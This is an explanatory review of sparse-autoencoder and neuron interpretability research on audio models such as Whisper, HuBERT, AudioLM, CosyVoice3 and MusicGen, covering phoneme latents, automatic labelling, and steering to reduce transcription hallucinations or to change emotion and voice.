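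Reid could name a sound for 40 of the first 50 neurons. Most were phonemes or short combinations, such as "m", "th" or "st", and a few were white noise or microphone noise. That is far more than Jermyn managed for neurons in the one-layer language model, but his blind ratings covered whole activation ranges, while her table relies on the strongest examples. When she listened to weaker examples, she found that some neurons that had seemed to respond to only one phoneme also responded to others. She also trained SAEs on the residual stream, and their latents often matched phonemes too. She found nothing recognisable by ear in the first two layers, and guessed that the neurons there respond to frequency patterns.

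She then tested how far information travels in the encoder by letting each position attend only to its k nearest neighbours on either side. With k = 75, or 1.5 seconds each way, the transcript of a chat show's introduction was still recognisable but contained mistakes. With k = 20, only "I'm joined today" remained, and with k = 10 there was no text. Most attention heads were very local, while one or two in each layer carried information further.

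Reid also replaced the encoder's output for the first second with its output for padding. The transcript lost its opening words, "hot ones", and was otherwise the same. Information about a word therefore stays close to the moment when someone says it, even in the last layer, so it makes sense to interpret a latent by asking what a listener would hear at the position where it is active.

The decoder had learned some language from transcripts alone. When Reid gave the encoder only padding and started the transcript with a given word, the decoder predicted words that commonly follow it. Its token vectors reflected sound as well as meaning, with "rug" close to "lug", "mug" and "tug". Neurons in its first layer responded to topics such as food, or to verbs for moving things.

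### Mozilla's replication

Konstantine Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* repeated some of this work in 2024 as part of Mozilla's Builders programme. Reid's phoneme labels held up, but the most negative values of the "m" neuron also occurred on "m" sounds, so a negative value did not necessarily mean that the sound was absent. A neuron for "j" often went from negative to positive and back to negative within one sound.

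Sadov took this as evidence that the neurons do not encode phonemes linearly. The shape of the GELU may be a simpler explanation. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, falls to about −0.17 at an input of around −0.75, and then rises. As the input to a "j" neuron rises from well below zero and falls back, the output dips just before and just after its peak. The values Sadov reported on either side of the peaks were between −0.17 and −0.15, close to the GELU's minimum.

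The project also trained SAEs on the residual stream of several Whisper models. One for Whisper tiny had only 200 latents, and many of them covered several similar phonemes. Turning down its latent for "th" removed that sound from several places in a transcript. A latent in large-v3 was active in gaps between words where one would expect a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas. That strength was far outside the model's normal range, as with the anger latent in GPT-2 XL.

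Some problems seen with SAEs on text models recurred in Whisper. TopK training left many latents dead despite the auxiliary loss, and an SAE with an L1 penalty collapsed when Sadov trained it on general sounds.

That experiment was a search for background noise, which a speech recogniser might be expected to discard. The TopK version found latents for laughter, keyboard clacking and bells. One responded to sirens, animal cries and crying babies. A siren and a crying baby both have a loud, wavering pitch, so this latent could have a single meaning if it responds to that pitch pattern, even though a listener who classifies sounds by their source would call it polysemantic. The words in a text usually make the shared property visible, but the right description of an audio latent may be an acoustic property that most people have no name for.

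### A larger study of Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work so far. The team, at Huawei, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and of HuBERT, a speech model with an encoder but no decoder. HuBERT learns without transcripts by predicting labels for masked stretches of audio, and these labels come from an earlier round of its own training. The base version has 12 layers and a width of 768, the same as Whisper small's encoder.

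The SAEs were BatchTopK with 6,144 latents (eight per dimension) and an average of 50 active at each position (the L0). Making the dictionary four times larger hardly changed the reconstruction error. At 50 positions per second, an L0 of 50 means 2,500 active latents per second of sound, although many of these are the same latent staying active across positions. The same L0 in GPT-2 would give about 170 active latents per second at normal speaking speed.

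Each SAE was trained on 500 million activations, more than the 300 million used for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. The 500 million activations came from just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds. If the speech runs at 150 words a minute, the audio contains only about ten million spoken words.

Aparin and colleagues classed a latent as specialised if it was active in a much larger share of recordings from one category than from the others. By this measure, Whisper surprisingly had more latents for music than for speech, with music peaking at around 28 per cent and speech at around 13. They suggest that Whisper represents speech more compactly. The SAE's training data may instead explain the result, because it contained more music than speech, and a dictionary tends to use more of its latents for whatever it has to reconstruct most often.

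### Which latents return after retraining

Dictionaries for text can change a lot from one random seed to another. To test this for audio, Aparin and colleagues counted two latents as a match if both were active at more than half of the positions where at least one was. Two latents that are each active at 300 positions, for example, have to share more than 200 of them.

This is the share of HuBERT's 6,144 latents that had a match in another SAE:

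| HuBERT layer | Other seed, tested on speech | Other seed, environmental sounds | Other seed, music | Whisper, tested on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 2% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% | 2% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% | 3% |

The paper's main claim is that over 50 per cent of latents are consistent across seeds. This is true of HuBERT's late layers on speech, but not of its early layers. The measure may understate consistency in some cases, because a latent that is never active on the test recordings cannot match anything. For Whisper, the published tables compare the finished SAEs with the same SAEs halfway through training, not with SAEs trained from other seeds. At the halfway point, 76 per cent of the latents in the last layer already had a match.

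Almost no latents match between HuBERT and Whisper. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' training data and objectives. Timing could also explain some of the mismatch. If one model marks the start of a vowel and the other marks its end, their latents share few positions and count as different, even though both detect the vowel. The result still weakens the idea that an SAE simply lists the sounds in the data, because both sets of SAEs were trained on the same recordings and should then have learned similar latents.

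### Phonemes and the vowel "A"

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, had already found that a small group of latents from HuBERT's final MLP layer consistently lined up with phonetic events. Aparin and colleagues measured how well latents from the last layers of Whisper and HuBERT matched phonemes. They used a forced aligner to find the phoneme at each position, and labeled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme occurred at more than half of the positions where the latent was active. They counted a position as correct if any active latent had the right label. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

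These figures are less impressive than they sound, because only one active latent needs the correct label. English has about 40 phonemes, so if ten active latents had randomly chosen labels, at least one would be correct 22 per cent of the time. With 50 active latents, this would rise to 72 per cent. Real labels are not random, and a threshold reduces the number of latents that count as active. But the paper gives no baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.92 reflects clean phoneme detectors.

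Another experiment used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet to test whether the latents separate one vowel from another. The team ranked the latents by how well they distinguished a chosen vowel, removed them one at a time, and trained a new classifier after each removal. They had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, to make "A" almost unrecognisable. Recognition of the other vowels stayed good until they had removed more than 27 per cent, which is not a large margin.

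Detecting a vowel was much easier, since one or two latents were enough to tell it from the others. The same pattern appeared in tests on a speaker's sex, background noise, accent and emotion. Between 10 and 150 latents captured most of the information for questions with two possible answers, and 500 to 3,000 did so for questions with five. Removing the information took about 2,000 latents.

Aparin and colleagues contrast these numbers with those for text, where removing tens of latents can be enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation. They conclude that speech is more redundant and that its features are more spread out. An accent, for example, affects vowels, rhythm and intonation, so removing its effect on vowels still leaves clues in the rhythm and intonation.

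However, the number depends heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which penalises large weights, removing only 160 to 400 latents erased a vowel from HuBERT's last layer. The team preferred the unregularised classifier because it can use any remaining trace of the vowel, but they acknowledge that having more latents than training examples made the unregularised classifiers unstable. It is also harder to remove information so thoroughly that no classifier can detect it than to stop a model from using it. The gap between speech and text is probably real, but comparing 1,152 with "tens" does not fairly measure its size.

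### Labels that miss the sound

Each layer has thousands of latents, too many to check by listening, so Aparin and colleagues first searched for latents that matched labels in existing sound collections. A latent in HuBERT's fourth layer detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, and both models had latents for laughter, sighs and sneezes. They found no reliable latent for breathing or animal sounds.

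The team also examined each latent by averaging the spectrograms of one-second clips around its strongest activations. If the energy in the average falls mostly to the right of centre, the latent is active just before speech or at its start. The averages showed that two latents in HuBERT's layer 11 marked the beginnings and ends of stretches of speech.

To label latents automatically, the team adapted the method used for text. They collected the moments when a latent was active, joined them into two-second pieces, and gave these to an audio captioning model. GPT-4o mini then merged the captions into one description. This revealed latents for ringing alarms, high-pitched beeping, birdsong and guitar, none of which the dataset's labels included.

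The captioning model labeled speech latents poorly. For example, one latent responded to the syllable "ba" but was labeled "a man is speaking". The model had learned mainly from music and general sounds, which gave it little training in describing phonemes. The team also made this worse by joining the short fragments where a latent was active into two-second clips. A latent for a single vowel might be active for less than a tenth of a second at a time, so a clip could contain 20 or more fragments from different people, which a captioning model may label as a conversation.

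As with text, only closely related examples, in this case speech without a "ba", would show that the label "a man is speaking" is too broad. The AudioSAE team did not score its labels on new clips. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does score its labels, but uses Gemini, Google's multimodal model, both to write and to judge them. The paper describes this as circular, because any consistent mistake by Gemini would raise the scores.

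AudioSAE also compared latents from Whisper and HuBERT with recordings of electrical brain activity from 19 people listening to audiobooks. It tested 1,000 latents from each model against the signal at one electrode. After correction for the number of tests, about 1 per cent of Whisper's latents and 1.5 per cent of HuBERT's correlated significantly with the signal, many of them latents for particular vowels. Some correlated with brain activity at almost no delay, although a brain needs time to process a sound. The encoders can look ahead, so a latent may be active at the end of a vowel, when the listener's brain is already responding to its beginning. The experiment shows that a few latents follow events that matter to listeners, but vowels would affect many measurements of speech, so it provides little evidence about how Whisper uses these latents.

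### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. Its training audio came from the internet, where music, noise or silence can have unrelated text attached, and the model may have learned to associate the two. Before transcribing, the decoder assigns a probability to a special "no speech" token. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip without speech as a false detection when this probability was below 0.5.

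They trained a logistic regression to predict false detections from the SAE latents and kept the 100 latents with the largest coefficients βⱼ, positive or negative. For these latents, the steering vector s is

sⱼ = −sign(βⱼ)

and it is zero for all the others. At every position, they encoded the activation, added the vector at strength α, and passed the decoded result on to the rest of Whisper:

x′ = D(f(x) + αs) + c

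This intervention lowers the activations of latents that predict false detections and raises those of latents that predict correct rejections, even where a latent would normally be inactive. It changes twice as many latents as are usually active at one position.

The table shows the share of false detections on three collections of non-speech audio and the word error rate on clear English speech. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For comparison, the team also steered with a difference-of-means vector instead of an SAE.

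| | Unmodified Whisper | SAE, no steering | Difference of means | SAE, α = 1 | SAE, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| FSD50K | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| WHAM | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Word error rate | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

At α = 1, false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11 on average, while the word error rate rose by 0.4 percentage points. This is one of the better practical results for SAEs in any type of model, since simpler vectors have often steered language models better than SAEs have. About a quarter of the improvement came from the SAE's reconstruction alone, mostly on WHAM, and the team could not explain why.

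At α = 3, Whisper almost never detected speech in noise, but it also got nearly every word of real speech wrong. The rate of word errors depended on which recordings the team used to choose the latents. The figures above are for latents chosen on FSD50K. With latents chosen on MUSAN, steering at α = 3 still kept false detections at 4 per cent or lower, and word errors rose only to 13.9 per cent.

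A lower false detection rate doesn't quite mean fewer invented sentences. The team measured one probability and did not check what Whisper wrote.

### Fewer hallucinations, worse Chinese

A follow-up from a few months later, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), uses a criterion for hallucination that is closer to Whisper's real behaviour. By default, Whisper discards a transcript only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1. It therefore keeps a transcript with a higher average log-probability even if the audio probably contains no speech. The study counts every transcript that passes this filter on a non-speech clip as a hallucination. Whisper small hallucinated on 72.6 per cent of about 27,000 test clips, and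 large-v3 on 86.9 per cent.

Linear classifiers predicted these hallucinations moderately well from the encoder, and better from later layers. SAE latents did about as well as raw activations. Averaged over layers, the classifiers for Whisper small had an AUC of 0.74 with latents and 0.76 with activations, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinating clip above a random non-hallucinating one. For large-v3, the AUC was 0.80 with latents and 0.77 with activations. Between 50 and 100 latents were enough for nearly all of this performance.

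The team tried two ways to steer. The multiplicative method scales each chosen latent up or down, so it has no effect on a latent that is at zero. The additive method adds or subtracts a multiple of the latent's average activation, which also works on inactive latents and doesn't overwhelm those that are usually weak. The additive method reduced hallucinations more when the team changed only a few latents. For Whisper small, they settled on 25 latents at three times their average activation. These are some of the results:

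| Whisper small | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clear English | Character error rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Difference of means, last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| SAE steering, layer 11 | 38.1% | 4.1% | 33.6% |
| SAE steering, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| SAE steering, layer 1 | 0.9% | 124.0% | 750.8% |

The study's main result is the fall from 72.6 to 14.1 per cent. The setting that produced it did little harm to the transcription of English speech but made the Chinese transcripts nearly useless. Part of the problem was the SAE itself, which the team says was trained on data containing no Chinese speech. Even without steering, replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the character error rate to an average of 30.4 per cent across layers.

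A low hallucination rate means little without a low error rate on real speech. In the last row, steering the first layer nearly eliminated hallucinations, but Whisper added so much extra text to its transcripts of real speech that the errors outnumbered the words spoken. The settings were tuned on the last layer, so this is not a fair test of steering the first layer.

On large-v3, steering ten latents in the last layer reduced the hallucination rate to 29.0 per cent. On one collection of city sounds, Calm-Whisper, which fine-tunes the few decoder attention heads most responsible for hallucinations, lowered the rate from 96.0 to 15.5 per cent, while SAE steering reached 30.7 per cent with one layer and 19.9 with two. Calm-Whisper also made fewer errors on speech. Fine-tuning therefore worked better, though steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and is easy to switch off.

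### Mistakes that begin before the decoder

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found evidence against a neat division in Whisper between an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that determines the words. The phoneme detectors in the encoder and the weak language model in the decoder suggest such a division. The paper used probes and interventions instead of SAEs, and studied Whisper large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers.

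Researchers created 700 synthetic recordings in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the more likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then took one part of the model at a time and replaced its activations with activations from white noise, or blended the two. Disrupting a part of the encoder recovered the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and disrupting a part of the decoder did so in 126. The encoder result suggests that the encoder does more than analyse sound, since disrupting it should not otherwise help Whisper transcribe "lice" correctly.

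The team concludes that expectations about meaning already exist in the encoder. This is plausible, but they tried every subcomponent on these sentences, and when two words are nearly tied, many kinds of disturbance could change which one the model outputs. Their probes add some support, since linear classifiers using the encoder's last layer distinguished spoken words from different categories, such as countries and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent. AudioSAE's phoneme labels could not have detected this information about meaning, because a latent that responds to both a sound and a type of word would be labelled with its most common phoneme.

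To follow the encoder layer by layer, Glazer and colleagues passed intermediate outputs directly to the decoder, skipping the layers above. Up to about layer 22, the decoder mostly produced nothing or a few punctuation marks. From layers 20 to 27, it sometimes started correctly and then made up the rest. At layer 26, for example, "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Layers 27 to 30 often led to endless repetition, and only the last two layers reliably gave fluent, correct transcripts. These failures show how readily the decoder continues a sentence when the sound gives it too little guidance. Because the decoder had never trained on intermediate layers, the words may still be present there.

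Repetition also occurs in normal use, and Glazer and colleagues traced much of it to a small part of the decoder, which an SAE on the encoder would not examine. They collected 102 recordings that made Whisper repeat itself. Replacing the output of the layer 23 cross-attention block with activations from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76 per cent of cases. Targeting a single head in layer 18, one of 640 by the team's count, suppressed repetition by 78.1 per cent.

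The decoder also appears to encode whether anyone is speaking while it hallucinates words, and this information could prevent many hallucinations. A linear probe on its residual stream separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, even though the team had chosen noise clips that Whisper transcribed as words. The speech and noise came from different collections, so the probe could have relied partly on differences in recording conditions.

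Comparing languages provides other evidence that the encoder represents meaning. If it does, a spoken sentence and its spoken translation should have similar vectors, which should make it possible to find the translation among many recordings. Names and loanwords sound alike in both languages, so they can help match the recordings by sound alone. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) therefore tests retrieval on sentences without such clues. Accuracy fell noticeably but could remain strong, especially in the final layers. The ability to match translations depended largely on training the model to translate speech as well as transcribe it. A recogniser trained only to transcribe might therefore have fewer features for meaning in its encoder, even with the same architecture.

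## Features in AudioLM-style generators

AudioLM's transformers read and predict discrete tokens, as GPT-2 does, while Whisper's encoder takes in a continuous spectrogram. Methods developed for text should therefore be easier to apply to AudioLM's transformers than to Whisper's encoder. However, AudioLM's tokens have no readable names. Two other networks produce them, and what a token sounds like depends on how those networks work.

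### Semantic and acoustic tokens

The semantic tokens come from w2v-BERT, a speech model that, like HuBERT, learns from audio without transcripts. One of its middle layers gives a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 40 milliseconds of sound. Borsos and colleagues used k-means to sort these vectors into 1,024 clusters, and each semantic token is the number of its vector's cluster.

The acoustic tokens come from SoundStream, a neural codec. Its encoder produces one vector every 20 milliseconds and approximates it with twelve codebooks, each a list of 1,024 vectors. The first codebook supplies the entry closest to the vector, and each later one supplies the entry closest to the remaining error. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the twelve entries. The first four codebooks give the coarse tokens, which carry information such as the speaker's voice and the recording conditions. The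 other eight give the fine tokens, which add detail.

Borsos and colleagues tested how well each type of token separates speech sounds by checking how often a recording of a word like "bit" was closer to "bet" than to another speaker's "bit". This error occurred 7.6 per cent of the time with semantic tokens and 26.6 per cent with acoustic tokens. Acoustic tokens were much better for rebuilding the sound, with an estimated quality of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.1 for semantic tokens.

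The team also kept the semantic tokens of real recordings and had AudioLM generate new acoustic tokens to go with them. A speech recogniser got 6.0 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original recordings, so most of the words were preserved. But the voices changed, and a classifier trained on 291 speakers identified the original speaker only 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for guessing. The team heard only slight changes in rhythm and intonation, so semantic tokens seem to carry both these and the words.

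### Three transformers in a row

AudioLM first generates the semantic tokens for a whole passage. A second transformer reads them and predicts the coarse tokens, and a third reads the coarse tokens and predicts the fine ones:

| Stage | Reads, per second of sound | Predicts, per second of sound | Training passage | Positions per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | – | 25 tokens | 30 s | 750 |
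| Coarse acoustic | 25 semantic tokens | 200 tokens (4 × 50) | 10 s | 2,250 |
| Fine acoustic | 200 coarse tokens | 400 tokens (8 × 50) | 3 s | 1,800 |

AudioLM therefore predicts 625 tokens for each second of sound, and its three transformers together process 850 positions.

The figures that include semantic tokens are upper limits, because the team removed consecutive repeats of these tokens in the first two stages. If a long vowel produces the same semantic token five times in a row, the transformer receives it only once, so a semantic position in these stages does not represent a fixed length of time.

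The piano version has only two stages. Its codec uses three levels with 16,384 entries each, and the second transformer predicts all three.

### What a decomposition would have to choose

Which stage to decompose depends on what a researcher hopes to find. Any latents for words or syntax should be easiest to find in the first transformer. It assigned a higher probability to a real word than to a similar-sounding non-word, such as "brick" over "blick", in 83.7 per cent of pairs whose real word occurs in a standard speech collection. It also assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one in 64.7 per cent of pairs. Latents for voices should appear in the second stage. The third stage processes three seconds at a time and does not receive the semantic tokens as input, so its latents probably concern fine details of the sound.

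The second stage also mixes semantic and coarse acoustic tokens. An SAE trained on all positions would get eight coarse tokens for every semantic one, or more once repeats are removed. Most of its features would probably represent acoustic detail, even though the semantic positions carry the words.

The four coarse tokens of a frame occupy four successive positions, and each codebook level has its own set of token numbers, so the transformer's input always identifies the current level. A single SAE for all levels might use latents to mark the level, or learn a separate version of the same voice feature for each level. Separate SAEs would avoid this but make it harder to see what the levels share. Sparsity figures would also need careful interpretation. With an L0 of 50, an SAE on the coarse positions would have 10,000 active latents per second of sound, four times as many as the AudioSAE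 dictionaries for Whisper, again counting a latent once for each position where it is active.

Interpreting the latents would be harder than in GPT-2. Multiplying a first-stage decoder direction by the output matrix would show which semantic tokens a latent promotes, but only as cluster numbers, so a researcher would have to listen to examples of each cluster. Listening would not work well for the higher codebook levels, whose entries are corrections to the levels below and do not correspond to sounds by themselves. A first-stage latent that matches a single semantic token would reveal little, because the input tokens already encode that k-means cluster.

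A researcher could also decompose the networks that make the tokens, much as *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does with other audio compressors.

No published study appears to have decomposed AudioLM itself. Borsos and colleagues provide audio samples and describe a classifier that detects AudioLM's speech, but they do not announce a release of the model's weights, which outsiders would need to record its activations. *MusicLM* (2023) uses the same scheme and token rates to generate music from text. The available evidence is from other generators that predict audio tokens, each of which resembles only part of AudioLM.

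### Text and speech in one residual stream

CosyVoice3 is a text-to-speech system whose language model takes text and predicts 25 speech tokens per second. Two other networks turn these tokens into sound. The language model plays a similar role to AudioLM's first stage, except that the input text determines the words spoken. Nikita Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on this language model in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*.

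The language model is a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text model with a residual stream of width 896. The study gives its depth as 28 layers in one place and 24 in another. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 24 layers for this size and 28 for the next size up, so 24 is correct, and the last layer is layer 23, counting from 0.

The SAEs were BatchTopK with 16,384 latents and an average of 50 active per position. They were trained on about 250 million tokens, which would be only about 2,800 hours of audio even if all of them were speech tokens.

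For each latent, the team looked at the 20 positions where it was most active. If at least 16 were speech tokens, they counted it as an audio latent, and if at most four were, as a text latent. The rest were mixed. The proportions changed greatly with depth:

| Layer | Text latents | Audio latents | Mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 45% | 43% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| 23 | 83% | 14% | 3% |

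Mixed latents were most common in layer 12, at 47 per cent. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine text and sound and that layers 16 to 20 determine which sound the model will produce next.

The large drop in mixed latents between layers 14 and 20 supports this, but the shares are hard to interpret. At normal speaking speed, a second of speech has 25 speech tokens and three or four text tokens. A latent that responded to both kinds equally would therefore have almost 90 per cent of its strongest activations on speech, and would usually count as an audio latent. The mixed latents at layer 0 need a different explanation from those in the middle layers. The study describes layer 0 as the output of the embedding step, before any attention, so the model cannot yet have matched sounds to words.

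The reversal in layer 23 is more surprising because the model is about to predict a speech token. The team suggests that the final layer returns to a space organised around the text vocabulary. However, the sequences recorded at that layer were much shorter than those from other layers and contained a larger share of text, which may explain part of the change.

Reconstruction was best in the early layers, where explained variance was 0.97 to 0.99, and worst in layer 20, at 0.82. In that layer, explained variance was 0.08 lower for speech positions than for text positions.

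### Labels for sounds and words

Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the labels. It received passages with the active token marked for text latents, one-second clips centred on the active token for audio latents, and both for mixed latents. It then rated how well each label fitted other examples, some from the same latent and some from different ones. The score is AUROC, the same metric as the AUC used to evaluate Whisper's hallucination classifiers, and guessing would give 0.5.

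In layer 20, text labels scored 0.921, audio labels 0.653 and mixed labels 0.558. The order was the same in the other layers the team scored.

The audio latents may be no less interpretable than the text latents, despite the gap. Many text latents respond to something simple and visible, such as a year, the letters "ang" or the word "British" in a description of an accent. A speech token lasts 40 milliseconds, so a one-second clip contains 25 of them, and Gemini is told only that the relevant one is near the middle. Using Gemini as both labeller and judge could raise the scores, but it could also lower them if Gemini recognises phonemes poorly and rejects correct labels. Only human listeners could determine which effect is larger.

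The labels for audio latents representing the sound "k" and a spoken "ing" had perfect scores. One mixed latent responded to the word "middle" in both text and speech, and another responded to both written and spoken stutters. These mixed latents may be part of the step where the model turns a written word into its sound, although the study does not trace their effects later in the network.

The team also trained probes to distinguish laughter, four emotions and eleven accents from neutral speech. From layer 8 on, probes on the raw activations were almost perfect. The best single latent for laughter reached an AUROC of 0.93 in layer 16 but only 0.70 in layer 20.

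These probes probably detect more than the speaking style. The neutral speech came from one collection and the laughter, emotions and accents from others, so differences in recording conditions could help separate them. At layer 0, a probe given only a recording's last speech token already scored 0.97 for emotion. If layer 0 comes before any attention, its input reflects only 40 milliseconds of sound, which can hardly be enough to recognise happiness or anger.

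### Laughter, gender and speed

Steering gave stronger evidence that some latents matter to the model. While CosyVoice3 generated speech, the team changed one layer 20 latent at the speech positions and left the text positions alone. They tested each change on 40 voices and ten texts:

| Latent | Measure | No steering | Negative steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | – | 0.791 |
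| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 | 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Length of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s | 2.75 s |

Other networks supplied the laughter and gender scores. The gender latent worked on both male and female voices.

These are large effects for single latents, but the team produced them by adding or subtracting 50 to 60 times a typical activation scale for the latent, which may be far outside its normal range, as with the anger latent in GPT-2 XL. The team also chose candidates by steering with them on a few samples and keeping those that worked. The main results include no comparison with a random direction or a difference-of-means vector. They also give no word error rate, although the team says that the spoken content stayed the same.

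The gender latent might not have a counterpart in AudioLM's first stage. Changing CosyVoice3's language model was enough to make a male voice sound female, so its speech tokens must affect the voice. AudioLM's semantic tokens contain very little information about who is speaking, so a similar latent would more likely appear in its second stage. A speech-rate latent might still appear in the first stage, because AudioLM's semantic tokens seem to carry rhythm.

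### Six latents for an emotion

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the comparisons that the CosyVoice3 study lacks. They worked on IndexTTS2, another system in which a language model predicts speech tokens and later networks produce the sound. IndexTTS2 takes the voice from one recording and the emotional style from another, so they could change the emotion while keeping the text and voice the same.

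Researchers generated 56,000 clips, one for each combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 16 of the language model, with 4,096 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. To find latents for anger, they compared the share of angry clips in which each latent was active at least once with the share of matching neutral clips. The two shares were similar for most latents, but the top six were active in every angry clip and in none of the neutral ones.

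This separation is unusually clean, though the latents might respond to something other than anger in the angry recordings. Tests of single latents show more clearly what they do. Raising one increased the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the speech louder without significantly changing its length. An emotion might then consist of several such changes, each with its own latent.

The team steered neutral speech towards an emotion by raising its six latents together. The table shows how closely the results matched real emotional speech according to another network, and how 20 listeners rated them from 0 to 5:

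| | Selected latents | Difference of means | Six random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to anger | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.892 |
| Similarity to happiness | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Similarity to sadness | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| Listeners: correct emotion | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Listeners: naturalness | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 |

The listeners' ratings show that the choice of latents matters. The automatic similarity scores provide little evidence of this, since random latents scored close to the selected ones for anger and sadness. The SAE's advantage over the difference-of-means vector is small in every row of the table. The SAE offers more insight into the parts of an emotion, but a researcher who only wanted angrier speech could skip training it.

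### Finding concepts in MusicGen

MusicGen generates music by predicting the tokens of a neural codec called EnCodec, and each position covers about 20 milliseconds of music. It has no separate semantic tokens, so a single transformer handles both the structure of a piece and the details of its sound. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) studies a small and a large version of MusicGen.

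They ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through the models without text prompts. For each model they recorded the residual stream at five layers, from layer 2 to the second-to-last. They then trained TopK SAEs with either 4 or 32 latents per dimension and either 32 or 100 active at a time, for a total of 40 SAEs and about 1.1 million latents.

Singh and colleagues kept only latents active in 1 to 25 per cent of validation clips. This left 4,697 latents, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Half of them came from a single SAE on layer 2 of the large model, and only 170 came from the small model.

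The filter removes many latents that could be good. A ten-second clip has about 500 positions, and a latent counts as active in the clip if it is active at any of them. Suppose a latent responds to a brief sound and is active at one position in a thousand. If these positions are spread at random, the latent will be active in 39 per cent of clips, and the filter will discard it as too common. A latent for a genre or an instrument can be active at as many positions and pass, because those positions are concentrated in fewer clips. The study also ranks clips by a latent's average activation over the whole clip, which again favours sustained properties.

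This may be why its examples are mostly instruments, genres and textures. One latent responds to taiko and other deep drums, one to baroque harpsichord, one to rock guitar solos, and one to hardstyle, a type of electronic dance music. The results give much less evidence about whether MusicGen has latents for single chords or drum hits.

### Sounds without a standard name

Other latents matched no established musical term. One activated on various electronic beeps and glitches, another on a single sustained note from any instrument, and a third on bell-like sounds with a wavering tone. A fourth activated on sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing and even loudness of a computer performance.

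Finding such groups is one of the main reasons to use an SAE instead of a probe. It is less certain that MusicGen itself treats each group as a unit. Computer-performed piano ballads sound alike, so an SAE might group them regardless of how the model processes them, just as it might group slanted sevens in MNIST. Three SAEs with different settings each had a latent for distorted rock in layer 36 of the large model, which is some evidence of consistency, although all three were trained on the same activations.

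To label the latents, the team gave Gemini the ten clips on which each latent was most active and asked what they had in common. They also ran the clips through classifiers from Essentia, an open-source music analysis library, which assign genres, moods and instruments from fixed lists. The team estimated that someone checking by hand would need 18 hours just to listen to ten clips for each of 655 latents.

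Eighty people then heard three clips per latent, picked the label that fitted best, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. Fixed categories worked better overall, but they cannot describe latents that fit no existing category. An automatic comparison of text and audio also favoured Essentia. On the same measure, Gemini Flash 1.5 beat three newer Gemini models, which could mean that Flash 1.5 writes better labels or that the measure is unreliable.

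### Steering a simple melody

The team steered the large model with one latent at a time while it generated music for the prompt "Simple melody". They added the latent's direction at its highest strength in its top examples, so the steering may have stayed closer to the latent's normal range than in the CosyVoice3 study. They counted a steered clip as an improvement if it was more similar to the top examples than the unsteered clip was.

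In total, 268 of the 1,071 latents passed, with rates between 15 and 35 per cent depending on the SAE. Singh and colleagues present this as proof that some latents can steer the model, but the other three quarters brought the music no closer to their own examples. This may be because the team added the direction throughout the clip, while the latent would normally be active only some of the time.

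A listening test used the 50 latents that steered best. Ten people each judged ten sets of three clips: one unsteered, one steered with a latent, and one steered in a random direction with the same strength. For each set, they chose the clip that matched an example of the target. They chose the latent-steered clip 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. The effect is therefore audible and specific to the latent's direction, at least for the best latents.

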